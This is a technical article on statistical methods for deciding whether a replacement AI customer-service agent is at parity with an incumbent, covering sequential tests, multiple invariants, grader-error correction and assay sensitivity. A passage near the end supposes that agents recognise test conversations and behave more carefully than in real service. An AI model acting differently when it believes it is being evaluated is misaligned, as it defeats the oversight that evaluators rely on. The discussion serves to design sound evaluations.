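One of Richter and colleagues' own results illustrates this. They compared translations by Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B, a model built for many languages, on up to 600 prompts. They set the tolerance ε to 0.0604, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test found no significant difference in ten repetitions, yet Aya's average score for translation quality was 0.123 and Llama's was 0.079. The true distance may well have been within such a wide tolerance, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that it was.

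### A sequential test that can declare parity

To declare parity, the bettor has to bet against the hypothesis that B is worse by at least the margin. For a margin on the ratio of the rates, this takes only multiplication. Suppose the company assigns customers at random to A and B in equal numbers, and wants to rule out that B breaks the rule twice as often. If B did, two thirds of all violations would be B's instead of half. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores clean runs:

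- A violation by A multiplies the wealth by (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5.
- A violation by B multiplies it by (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75.

If B's rate is exactly twice A's, the average factor is ⅓ × 1.5 + ⅔ × 0.75 = 1, and it falls below 1 if B's rate is higher. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can declare B non-inferior as soon as the wealth reaches that level.

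With 20 violations by A and 26 by B, the wealth is 1.5²⁰ × 0.75²⁶, or about 1.9. The result is inconclusive, but the company may continue the same test for as long as it likes. If the agents are equally good, the wealth reaches 20 after a little over 50 violations on average, or roughly 2,700 runs per agent at a 1% rate. That average number of violations is close to the 52 a single-look test needs for 80% power, although an unlucky sequence can take much longer.

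Showing equivalence also requires betting against the hypothesis that B is too much better. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) includes a sequential version of TOST that also stops when its evidence measure reaches 1/α. In simulations with up to 50 normally distributed observations and a true difference of zero, another test, designed for a symmetric band, had an evidence measure up to 54% larger on average than the sequential TOST's, and its probability of declaring equivalence was up to 16% higher.

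The choice of null hypothesis also determines when early stopping saves runs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, notes that sequential comparisons of close models may require almost the full benchmark. This applies to tests for a difference. A parity test finishes soonest when the replacement is at least as good as the incumbent, and takes longest when the difference is near the margin.

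Betting tests also let the evaluator use earlier results to choose the next cases without losing error control, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). But if the evaluator moves towards difficult conversations during the test, the parity verdict applies to that mixture of conversations and may not apply to those with ordinary customers.

### How AgentAssay uses sequential testing

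*AgentAssay*, published in March 2026, combines several of these methods in open-source software. For a single agent, it computes a 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate and compares it with a required threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise "inconclusive". With an observed pass rate of 90% and a threshold of 85%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a narrow pass after 200. A team that keeps adding runs until the agent passes is peeking, which the interval does not correct for.

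The comparison of a new version with an old one follows different rules. The new version fails if it is significantly worse and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest drop that matters. It passes if the difference is not significant and the test had at least 90% power to detect a drop of δ. This is the power approach that Schuirmann criticised. A version that is worse by exactly δ can pass up to 10% of the time. As Schuirmann's critique predicts, more data can also change a pass to "inconclusive", because a drop smaller than δ can become significant.

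Bhardwaj uses the SPRT to save runs, but his version tests one agent against a fixed threshold rather than comparing two. When deciding whether to deploy an update, the software collects runs under the SPRT, then applies the comparison test as if the number of runs were fixed in advance. The SPRT can therefore stop before there are enough runs for the comparison. With δ = 10 pp, Bhardwaj's formula requires 78 runs per version for 90% power, even if the old version never fails. If the SPRT stops after 22 clean runs, the power condition is not met, and the verdict should be "inconclusive".

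The figure of 22 comes from his main experiment, in which the SPRT reduced the number of runs from 100 by 78%. Every run in that experiment passed, so the test always stopped at the earliest possible point. Savings are smaller when agents sometimes fail. In Bhardwaj's example of an agent that should pass 90% of the time, the SPRT's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed test. (He reports 52 and 34.)

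The experiment also cannot show how well the software detects a worse agent, because no pass rate fell. Bhardwaj reports that a comparison of "behavioural fingerprints", such as tool use and length of output, had 86% power where pass rates had none. But he describes no deliberate change to the agents, so the differences it detected could be false alarms. He says experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation.

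Another feature, the "warm start", lets results from the previous version count towards the new one. Bhardwaj says that the added error remains small if the earlier results come from at most 20 runs. But with a threshold of 90% and δ = 10 pp, 20 clean runs of the old version put the starting value past the limit for a pass, so the new version would pass before it had been run.

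## One verdict from several invariants

The running example has a single rule, but a customer-service agent usually has several. For instance, it should also never reveal one customer's details to another or promise a refund above the limit. Suppose the company has written ten invariants and wants one decision about B. The evaluator can test whether the agents differ on any rule, or whether they are at parity on every rule. Only the test for any difference needs a stricter significance level as the number of rules grows.

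### A difference anywhere

Suppose A and B have equal true violation rates on all ten rules, and the evaluator tests each rule for a difference at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) gives similar figures for drug trials that can succeed on any of several outcomes. If each outcome is tested at the 2.5% level, the chance of a false success is about 10% for four outcomes and 22% for ten.

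The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level α by the number of tests, M. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' separate chances, which is M × α/M = α. For ten rules and an overall level of 5%, each test uses the 0.5% level.

The correction makes real differences harder to find. With 2,000 tasks per agent, the chance of detecting a rise in one rule's violation rate from 1% to 2% falls from 74% to 42%.

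### Parity everywhere

The claim that B is at parity on all ten rules is false if B lies outside the margin on even one. The evaluator can test every rule at the full 5% level, provided B has to pass all ten tests. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then B is outside the margin on at least one rule; call it rule j.
2. The evaluator declares parity only if all ten tests pass, which includes the test for rule j.
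3. The test for rule j wrongly passes B at most 5% of the time.
4. All ten tests together cannot pass more often than that one test does, so the chance of false parity is at most 5%.

This is the intersection-union principle, which is also why TOST needs no correction for its two tests. The proof holds regardless of how the ten tests are correlated. If the company wants two-sided equivalence on every rule, the evaluator runs twenty one-sided tests, each still at 5%.

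*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves both results for product experiments at the music service Spotify. It explains that they differ because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm when searching for any difference, but adds a chance for B to fail when every test must pass.

Statisticians call a test for any difference a *union-intersection* test, which is easily confused with an *intersection-union* test because the names are so similar. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, Berger corrects blog commenters who had credited him with the union-intersection method when he had used the intersection-union method.

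Applying the Bonferroni correction to the parity tests would be a mistake. B must pass every test, so the chance of wrongly declaring parity is already at most 5%, and often well below that. For example, if B is worse by exactly the margin on two independent rules, it passes both tests only 0.25% of the time. Running a non-inferiority test at the 0.5% level instead of 5% would require almost 90% more runs for the same 80% power.

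### The price in power

Requiring every test to pass makes true parity hard to demonstrate. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), which applies the principle to several analyses of one medical treatment, also warns that it can have low power. The table assumes independent tests:

| Invariants | False alarm somewhere, difference tests at 5% | All parity tests pass, 90% power each | Power each test needs for 80% overall |
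|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 73% | 93% |
| 5 | 23% | 59% | 96% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 98% |
| 20 | 64% | 12% | 99% |

With ten invariants, each tested at 90% power, two agents with identical violation rates would pass all the tests only 35% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that at 80% power per test, the figure is below 11%.

They recommend correcting the power instead of the significance level. If the company accepts a 20% chance of missing true parity, it divides that 20% among the ten tests, so each may miss at most 2% of the time. For non-inferiority at a margin of 1 pp and violation rates of 1%, this increases the number of tasks needed per agent from about 1,200 to 2,700. A grader can check each conversation against all ten rules, so the company does not need ten separate windows.

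These figures assume that A and B have equal true violation rates. If B is slightly worse than A on one rule, or if one rule has a much tighter margin, that rule's test will largely determine the chance of an overall pass. The evaluator should therefore calculate power for each rule separately.

### What the company may relax

The proof uses only the test for rule j, so each rule can have its own margin and statistical method. The company might set a margin of 0.1 percentage points for closing an account without confirmation and 1 percentage point for changing a delivery note. Spotify's framework likewise gives each metric its own margin.

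However, separate margins can add up. With ten margins of 0.5 pp, B could pass every test and still commit almost five more violations per 100 conversations. The company can prevent this by adding an eleventh test, on the share of conversations with any violation. This test needs no correction either, because B must pass all eleven.

The company can get a partial verdict by ranking the rules by severity before the window. The evaluator then tests them in that order, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first failure. If B passes three tests and fails the fourth, the company may claim parity on the first three rules. The chance that this claim is wrong for at least one rule is at most 5%, because the first rule on which B is outside the margin would have to pass its 5% test.

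An evaluator who tests each of the ten rules at the 5% level and then lists the ones that passed can have a more than 5% chance of listing a rule wrongly. If B is worse than A by exactly the margin on every rule and the tests are independent, at least one rule will wrongly pass 40% of the time. To keep that figure at 5%, the evaluator has to apply the Bonferroni correction.

The company also cannot accept nine passes out of ten and still claim parity on all ten rules, since B could break one rule in half of all conversations and pass on the other nine. Nine passes can support the weaker claim that B is at parity on at least nine rules, but each test then has to use the 2.5% level, because if B is outside the margin on two rules, a wrong pass on either is enough for a false verdict. Dropping a rule because B failed it is worse, since the evaluator could keep dropping failed rules until B passed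 all that remained.

The company can also add vetoes. Spotify requires every protected metric to be non-inferior and also blocks a release if any metric is significantly worse. This second rule would stop a replacement that is within the margin but clearly worse than the incumbent. Vetoes can only lower the rate of false parity, but they need a correction for multiple tests because any one of them can block the replacement by chance. With ten uncorrected vetoes at 5%, the company would reject an identical agent 40% of the time, however many runs it collected.

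Spotify also requires at least one metric to improve, and divides the significance level among the metrics that could meet this requirement. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority with Multiple Endpoints* (2023) combines a similar pair of requirements in a single test. The test uses one significance level for all the outcomes, derived from their number, their correlation and the margins. In the paper's simulations, it had more power than the existing methods, which test the two requirements separately.

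### A pooled rate can hide a serious loss

Some evaluators avoid multiple tests by adding up the violations of all rules and comparing the totals. Suppose the company has only two rules. The minor one is to give the customer a reference number, and the serious one is the account rule. Each agent does 2,000 tasks:

| Rule | Violations by A | Violations by B | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
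| Give a reference number | 200 (10.0%) | 160 (8.0%) | −2.0 pp | −3.5 to −0.5 pp |
| Never change an account without confirmation | 20 (1.0%) | 60 (3.0%) | +2.0 pp | +1.3 to +2.7 pp |
| Both rules, 4,000 checks | 220 (5.5%) | 220 (5.5%) | 0 | −0.8 to +0.8 pp |

The pooled rates are equivalent at ±1 pp, although B makes three times as many unconfirmed account changes. Scoring the share of runs with no violations would have the same problem, since that share is 89% for each agent if no run broke both rules.

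More data would not help, because the interval would only narrow around zero, but giving serious violations more weight would. If an unconfirmed account change counts ten times as much as a missing reference number, A scores 400 and B scores 760. But this weighting still treats ten missing reference numbers as equal to one unconfirmed change. If the company would not accept more unconfirmed changes in return for fewer missing reference numbers, whatever the ratio, it has to test the account rule separately.

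### Three tests for a loss on any task

Kübler and colleagues, who use McNemar's test to check whether compression has made a language model less accurate, also had to combine results from several benchmarks. Their null hypothesis is that accuracy has not changed on any of them, and the alternative is that it has fallen on at least one. They propose three tests:

- The *pooled test* adds up the discordant questions from all benchmarks and applies one McNemar test to the totals.
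- The *max drop test* measures the loss on each benchmark in standard errors and takes the largest. It then simulates how large the biggest loss would be if a fair coin decided every discordant question.
- *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value pᵢ for each of T benchmarks and adds them up as −2 × Σ ln pᵢ. Without any loss, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

Kübler and colleagues compared the tests' power in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks. The pooled test did best when the original model won 52% of the discordant questions on every benchmark. When it won 58% on one benchmark and 50% on the others, the max drop test did best, and each benchmark without a loss only added noise to the pooled total. Fisher's method ranked between the other two in both cases.

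One of their real models shows the difference. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, and the intervals here are calculated from the published counts:

| Benchmark | Questions | Only original correct | Only compressed correct | Accuracy lost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 1.1 pp | +0.5 to +1.7 pp |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.9 pp | +0.1 to +1.7 pp |
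| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.7 pp | −1.5 to +3.0 pp |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.7 pp | −0.1 to +1.4 pp |
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | −0.1 pp | −0.4 to +0.3 pp |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | −0.2 pp | −0.4 to 0.0 pp |
| All | 25,282 | 577 | 549 | 0.1 pp | −0.1 to +0.3 pp |

The pooled test gives a p-value of 0.21, the max drop test 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. A net gain of 25 questions on the large MMLU-Pro set outweighs a net loss of 20 on GPQA and MuSR. The two small p-values remain significant after correcting for the use of three tests.

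All three methods test for a loss on at least one benchmark, so a large p-value from any of them is not evidence of parity on all six. With a margin of ±2 pp, the model is equivalent to the original on five benchmarks. The sixth, IFEval, shows no significant loss but has too few questions to establish equivalence, so the overall parity verdict at this margin is inconclusive. The evidence of a loss comes mainly from GPQA, where the model is probably worse, but by less than 2 pp.

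### A study of safety scores

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first posted in March 2026, Gringras examined whether safety scores measured on a bare language model still hold once the model runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that controls how it works through a task. Gringras tested for both differences and equivalence on several safety benchmarks.

He gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model use simple tools between steps of reasoning. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results. The questions came from four sources covering social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests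 (XSTest and OR-Bench). The analysis covers 60,112 scored responses.

Gringras preregistered a margin of ±2 pp, which he considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Across all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 pp. Both effects were significant (p = 0.017 after correction for three comparisons), and both 90% intervals (−1.19 to −0.30 pp and −1.37 to −0.28 pp) were within the margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 pp, possibly in part because most of the partial questions no longer contained the answer options.

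The evidence for equivalence is stronger than the evidence for a difference. Neither small effect is significant if Opus 4.6 is left out. In a cruder analysis that ignores the shared questions, both 95% intervals include zero, but both 90% intervals still fit within ±2 pp.

The results for single benchmarks look quite different. This table gives the change in the share of safe responses in percentage points, with 90% intervals, and a dagger marks equivalence at ±2 pp:

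| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3)† | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7)† | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3)† | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3)† | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons are equivalent, while six are entirely outside the band and two are inconclusive. No scaffold is at parity on every benchmark, even under a non-inferiority test, which ignores improvements. The four equivalent results were also picked from 12 tests, so they need a correction for multiple comparisons. A rough recalculation with a Bonferroni correction leaves three, because the interval for ReAct on sycophancy becomes too wide.

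The multi-agent scaffold's pooled effect of −0.8 pp mostly reflects a large loss on bias, partly offset by gains on truthfulness and sycophancy. It also depends on how many questions each benchmark contributed. With twice as many BBQ questions and the same behaviour, the pooled effect would have been about −2.4 pp, which is outside the margin. Gringras treats the benchmark results as primary and the pooled figure as a summary index, since each benchmark defines a safe response differently.

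Even a result for one benchmark can hide opposite changes in different models, because it is an average. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it made Opus 4.6's score 16.8 pp worse and Llama 4's 18.8 pp better. A company that uses only one of these models needs the result for that model. However, 500 questions are too few to test for equivalence within ±2 pp. If the safe-response rate is 90%, a test with 80% power would need about 3,900 questions per configuration with separate samples, or fewer if both configurations answer the same questions.

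## Scoring errors and insensitive tests that make systems look alike

The calculations so far assume that the grader labels every run correctly. In practice, the grader is often another language model, which misses some violations and flags some clean runs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of violations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs it leaves unflagged. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents, its errors make the agents look more alike than they are.

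### How grading errors shrink a difference

Let r be an agent's true violation rate, s the grader's sensitivity and c its specificity. The grader flags a share s of the violations and a share 1 − c of the clean runs, so the observed rate is

s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r) = (s + c − 1) × r + (1 − c).

The last term is the same for both agents, so it cancels in the difference between their observed rates, which equals the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags violations and clean runs at the same rate. A grader with a J of 0 would show equal rates for any two agents.

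Suppose the grader catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, so J is 0.69. True violation rates of 1% for A and 2% for B then appear as about 1.7% and 2.4%. The difference falls from 1 percentage point to 0.69, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

This raises the risk of false parity. If the margin is 1 pp, B is worse by exactly that amount, so a non-inferiority test with perfect grading would pass it 5% of the time. With this grader, B passes about 17% of the time with 2,000 tasks per agent and about 71% with 20,000. More tasks make the error more likely because the estimate converges on 0.69 pp, which is inside the margin.

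An evaluator who knows J can multiply the margin by it and test the flagged rates against the resulting margin of 0.69 pp. This restores the 5% error rate but requires more data. If both agents' true rate is 1%, reaching 80% power takes about 4,300 tasks per agent instead of 1,200.

People can also review the flagged runs. At a true rate of 1%, about 59% of this grader's flags are false alarms, because clean runs far outnumber violations. In the example, reviewers would read about 82 of the 4,000 conversations, and removing the false alarms would leave rates of 0.7% and 1.4%. The ratio is 2 again, so a test with a ratio margin is no longer biased. The difference is still too small, because reviewing only flagged runs doesn't find the violations that the grader missed.

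### A grader that errs differently on the two agents

The constant factor applies only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both agents. Its error rates may differ because the agents write differently. For example, B might tell customers "as you confirmed" when they have not, and a grader that accepts this claim will miss those violations.

| | True rates (A, B) | Violations caught (A, B) | Clean runs flagged (A, B) | Observed rates (A, B) |
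|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error creates a gap | 1%, 1% | 70%, 70% | 1%, 2% | 1.69%, 2.68% |
| Error hides a gap | 1%, 2% | 70%, 35% | 1%, 1% | 1.69%, 1.68% |

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for the distortion. For each agent, let the grader's bias be

b = (false-alarm rate) × (1 − r) − (miss rate) × r.

The observed difference then exceeds the true difference by B's value of b minus A's. The grader's overall accuracy does not determine this excess.

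Crayton tested an automatic scorer on answers to questions about invented cities, films and scientists. Six language models answered, and follow-up prompts then put different kinds of pressure on them. The scorer had to flag unsupported claims. Over 288 answers its F₁ score was 0.916, which looks good, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. (With so few answers per prompt, that spread was not statistically significant.)

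A check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. Telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 pp compared with a neutral prompt when measured with the scorer, but by only 2.3 pp when measured with a separate rater, with a 95% interval that included zero. The difference between the two estimates was 7.0 pp, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8 pp. Crayton compared prompts rather than systems, but the formula is the same. The main weakness is that the rater was also a language model, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic graders rather than error against human judgement.

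Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro to check how well Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 pp higher than Qwen's, but the estimate from the judge's verdicts was 12.7 pp lower, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, the true difference was only 0.3 pp, but the judge's verdicts made Gemma appear 4.6 pp less accurate than Qwen, and that interval also excluded zero.

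### Correcting the rates with human labels

If people label some of the runs, the evaluator can estimate the grader's errors and remove their average effect. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medical screening, solves the equation for the observed rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

An observed rate of 1.69% gives (0.0169 − 0.01)/0.69, or 1.0%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to language-model judges and derive an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and c. With n graded runs, an observed rate p, an estimated true rate r, and human labels for m₁ violations and m₀ clean runs, the squared standard error is approximately

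[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s + c − 1)².

Dividing by J² widens the interval even if s and c are known exactly, and the two middle terms widen it further. When violations are rare, most of the added uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the evaluator should label mostly clean runs.

In the running example, A's 20 violations and B's 26 would lead this grader to flag about 34 and 38 runs. Suppose people label 1,000 clean runs and 100 violations, either as one set for both agents or as a separate set of that size for each:

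| Grading | 90% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|
| No errors | −0.25 to +0.85 pp |
| Raw flags | −0.49 to +0.89 pp |
| Corrected, one set of labels for both agents | −0.71 to +1.29 pp |
| Corrected, separate labels for each agent | −1.17 to +1.75 pp |

With the raw flags, the agents pass as equivalent at ±1 pp. After either correction the result is inconclusive.

One shared set takes less work and gives a narrower interval, because an error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects both agents and cancels. But it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both agents. When Fiedler applied a shared correction to the biology results, the estimate moved from −12.7 to −33.0 pp, further from the true +4.8 pp, because dividing by a small J amplified the error.

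Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. A shared correction should be used only if that interval includes zero, but an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify one. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction gave a difference of −8.9 percentage points between two systems that were nearly tied.

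*Prediction-powered inference* takes a random sample of each agent's runs for people to label. The sample gives an unbiased violation rate, and the grader's verdicts on the remaining runs make it more precise:

estimate = (human rate in the sample) + λ × (flagged rate in the other runs − flagged rate in the sample).

Suppose people label 500 of A's 2,000 runs and find six violations (1.2%), while the grader flags 2.0% of those 500 runs and 1.6% of the other 1,500. The labelled sample apparently contains more than its share of suspicious runs, so the estimate should be below 1.2%. With λ = 1, as in the original method, it is 0.8%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. Here λ is about 0.4, and the estimate is 1.04%.

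The gain can be small when violations are rare. With the example grader and a true rate of 1%, even unlimited graded runs reduce the variance by only 28%, which is the same reduction as labelling 40% more runs by hand. Setting λ = 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. If the grader flagged only 0.1% of clean runs instead of 1%, the variance would fall by 61%.

The two methods need different labelled samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased even if the labelled set has a larger share of violations than the evaluation window, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. The evaluator can therefore collect violations from any source that meets this condition. Basic prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the window, and 500 random runs may contain only five violations. *Prediction-Powered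 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that applications of this method to AI evaluation also mostly assume that evaluators choose tasks without regard to earlier results.

In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ with separate labels did best, estimating a difference of −0.9 pp with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 pp. In biology it got the direction right but overestimated the difference at +14.9 pp, and its interval excluded the true value. The Rogan–Gladen estimator with separate labels gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 pp. No correction made up for a judge that could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

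### When the correction is unusable

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its classifier's specificity as 91 out of 94, so any observed rate below 3.2% gives a negative estimate, which the paper sets to zero. For a violation rate near 1%, 94 labelled clean runs would be far too few. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

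A violation rate can't be corrected for grader error if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge for agents that carry out customers' transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the known types of defect. In one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, it reported a defect rate of 0%. If two agents both score 0% with such a judge, their equal scores are almost no evidence of parity.

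A corrected interval can also be too wide to support any verdict. Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 labelled answers per prompt and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 pp. When the rater labelled every matched case, the interval was +2.1 to +11.8 pp. For a few hundred runs, it may be better to spend the labelling budget on having humans grade every run.

### The same outputs under another scoring rule

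Simple scoring software can distort results as much as a language-model judge can. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has numerical answers, but models reply with several lines of working. An *answer-extraction filter* picks out the number to score as the final answer. When Singh changed this filter for one model, the model's reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, although its output was identical. This increase was larger than any effect of compression in his paper.

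The finding concerns one model on one benchmark. Singh presents it in the introduction as part of a small exploratory study, but later describes it as a configuration defect that prompted the study. In the study, he kept the model fixed and changed the evaluation settings in five ways. For each change, the number of answers that switched between correct and incorrect was 0.84 to 1.59 times the number that switched when he replaced the model with a compressed version.

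If A's score came from one filter and B's from the other, two identical agents would differ by 33 pp. Using the poor filter for both avoids this false difference but hides real ones. If the higher score is correct and the poor filter never marks a wrong answer as right, it detects only 41% of right answers, so a true difference of 5 pp would appear as 2 pp.

Choosing a scoring rule sometimes means choosing what to measure. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), language models tutored simulated students, who then each attempted a test problem. On the same 2,250 dialogues, the students' success rate was 42.1% if the answer had to match exactly and 81.3% if a language-model judge could also credit sound reasoning. An evaluator should therefore declare the scoring rule along with the margin, and keep the outputs so that others can rescore them.

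### Tests that cannot tell systems apart

Even perfect grading cannot reveal a difference between two agents if the tasks give the worse one no chance to fail. Such a test lacks *assay sensitivity*, which ICH E10 (2000), the international guideline on choosing control groups in clinical trials, defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If nearly all patients would recover without treatment, a trial will find a useless drug equivalent to a good one. A trial of equivalence will therefore succeed when it lacks assay sensitivity, whereas a trial designed to show a difference will fail.

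Suppose again that A breaks the account rule in 10% of conversations in which the customer presses it to skip the confirmation, and B breaks it in 20%. If 10% of real customers apply this pressure, the violation rates in service are 1% and 2%. If only 2% of the test tasks contain such pressure, the rates in the test are 0.2% and 0.4%. With 2,000 tasks per agent, B would pass a non-inferiority test with a 0.5 pp margin about half the time, although its violation rate in service is 1 pp higher. If no task contains pressure, both agents get perfect scores.

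A test can also be insensitive because the agents recognise it. Test conversations may use invented names or follow a script, and a language model may be more careful when it notices these signs. Suppose both agents recognise 90% of the test tasks and never break the rule in those. Violation rates of 1% and 3% in real use would then appear as 0.1% and 0.3% in the test.

### A control known to be worse

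Drug trials can demonstrate assay sensitivity by giving a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect. An evaluator can similarly include a control agent known to be worse than A, and accept a verdict of parity for B only if the evaluation detects a difference between the control and A. This extra condition cannot raise the chance of false parity, because it can only block a parity verdict.

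The control should be worse than A by about the margin. Suppose that A breaks the rule in 21% of runs when its prompt lacks the confirmation instruction. The evaluator can use this version for a random 5% of the control's tasks and fresh runs of the normal A for the rest. The control's violation rate is then 2%, which is 1 pp higher than A's. The grader should not know which runs belong to the control.

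With 2,000 tasks per agent and perfect grading, an ordinary significance test would detect this control about 74% of the time. With the grader that catches 70% of violations and flags 1% of clean runs, the test would detect it only about 34% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 6,600 tasks per agent. If the evaluation does not detect the control, the company should treat the parity result as inconclusive.

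A control that is far worse than A is easy to detect, so detecting it is little evidence that the test can detect a small difference. Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K questions. For one model, the methods differed by 9.7 pp, or 5.65 standard errors. At that precision, a difference of 2 pp, which is Singh's margin, would be only about 1.2 standard errors and could go undetected on the same questions.

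The evaluator also has to confirm that the control behaves worse. Lee, Woo and colleagues gave some tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis of the student's misunderstanding, and the success rate barely changed. They conclude that the tutors made little use of the diagnosis, but an outcome measure that does not respond to worse tutoring could produce the same result. For the account rule, people can check the control before the test by reading a sample of its conversations and counting the violations.

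Detecting the control shows only that the evaluation can detect the control's kind of failure. An agent without the confirmation instruction may openly change accounts without confirmation, which is easy to grade, while B may falsely claim that the customer confirmed. Several controls with different faults would cover more cases, and each invariant needs its own. A control also cannot show whether B recognises the test. If the control does not recognise the test, or does not become more careful when it does, it will fail visibly while B behaves well until B enters service. Comparing the agents on live conversations, with customers assigned at random, removes the artificial signs of a test, but any violations then affect real customers.

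## Equal rates and different behaviour

Suppose the grader makes no errors, the test tasks are as difficult as real conversations, and A and B each break the account rule in exactly 1% of runs. The two systems may still break it in different conversations, and may treat customers differently even when both follow it. The company therefore has to decide whether equal rates are enough to declare parity.

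### Three notions of sameness

Let q_A(x) be the probability that A breaks the rule on task x, and q_B(x) the same probability for B.

- *Equal rates*: q_A(x) and q_B(x) have the same average over all tasks.
- *Agreement task by task*: q_A(x) = q_B(x) for every task x.
- *Equal output distributions*: at every point in every conversation, A and B give each possible response, including each action, with the same probability.

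Equal output distributions imply agreement task by task, provided that customers and tools react to both agents in the same way. Agreement implies equal rates, because equal numbers have equal averages. Neither implication holds in reverse:

- **Equal rates without agreement:** A always breaks the rule on 20 of the 2,000 tasks, and B always breaks it on 20 others.
- **Agreement without equal distributions:** A and B always break the rule on the same 20 tasks, but B is curt with customers and refuses refunds that A would grant.

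Two agents can agree in this sense and still get different results on some tasks. If 40 tasks each carry a 50% risk for both agents, A and B will get different results on about 20 of them, as will two runs of A.

### The same rate with different customers

When A and B each break the rule on 20 tasks, with no overlap, 40 tasks are discordant. The paired 90% interval for the difference in rates is ±0.52 pp, so the agents are equivalent at ±1 pp. With ten times as many tasks and the same pattern, the interval would narrow to ±0.16 pp. More data would therefore strengthen the verdict of parity, even though the agents break the rule on entirely different tasks.

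The share of discordant tasks, on which only one of the two agents commits a violation, cannot exceed the sum of their violation rates. If each agent has a 1% violation rate, they must have the same result on at least 98% of tasks. By contrast, two models that each answer half of a test correctly could differ on every question, with one right and the other wrong.

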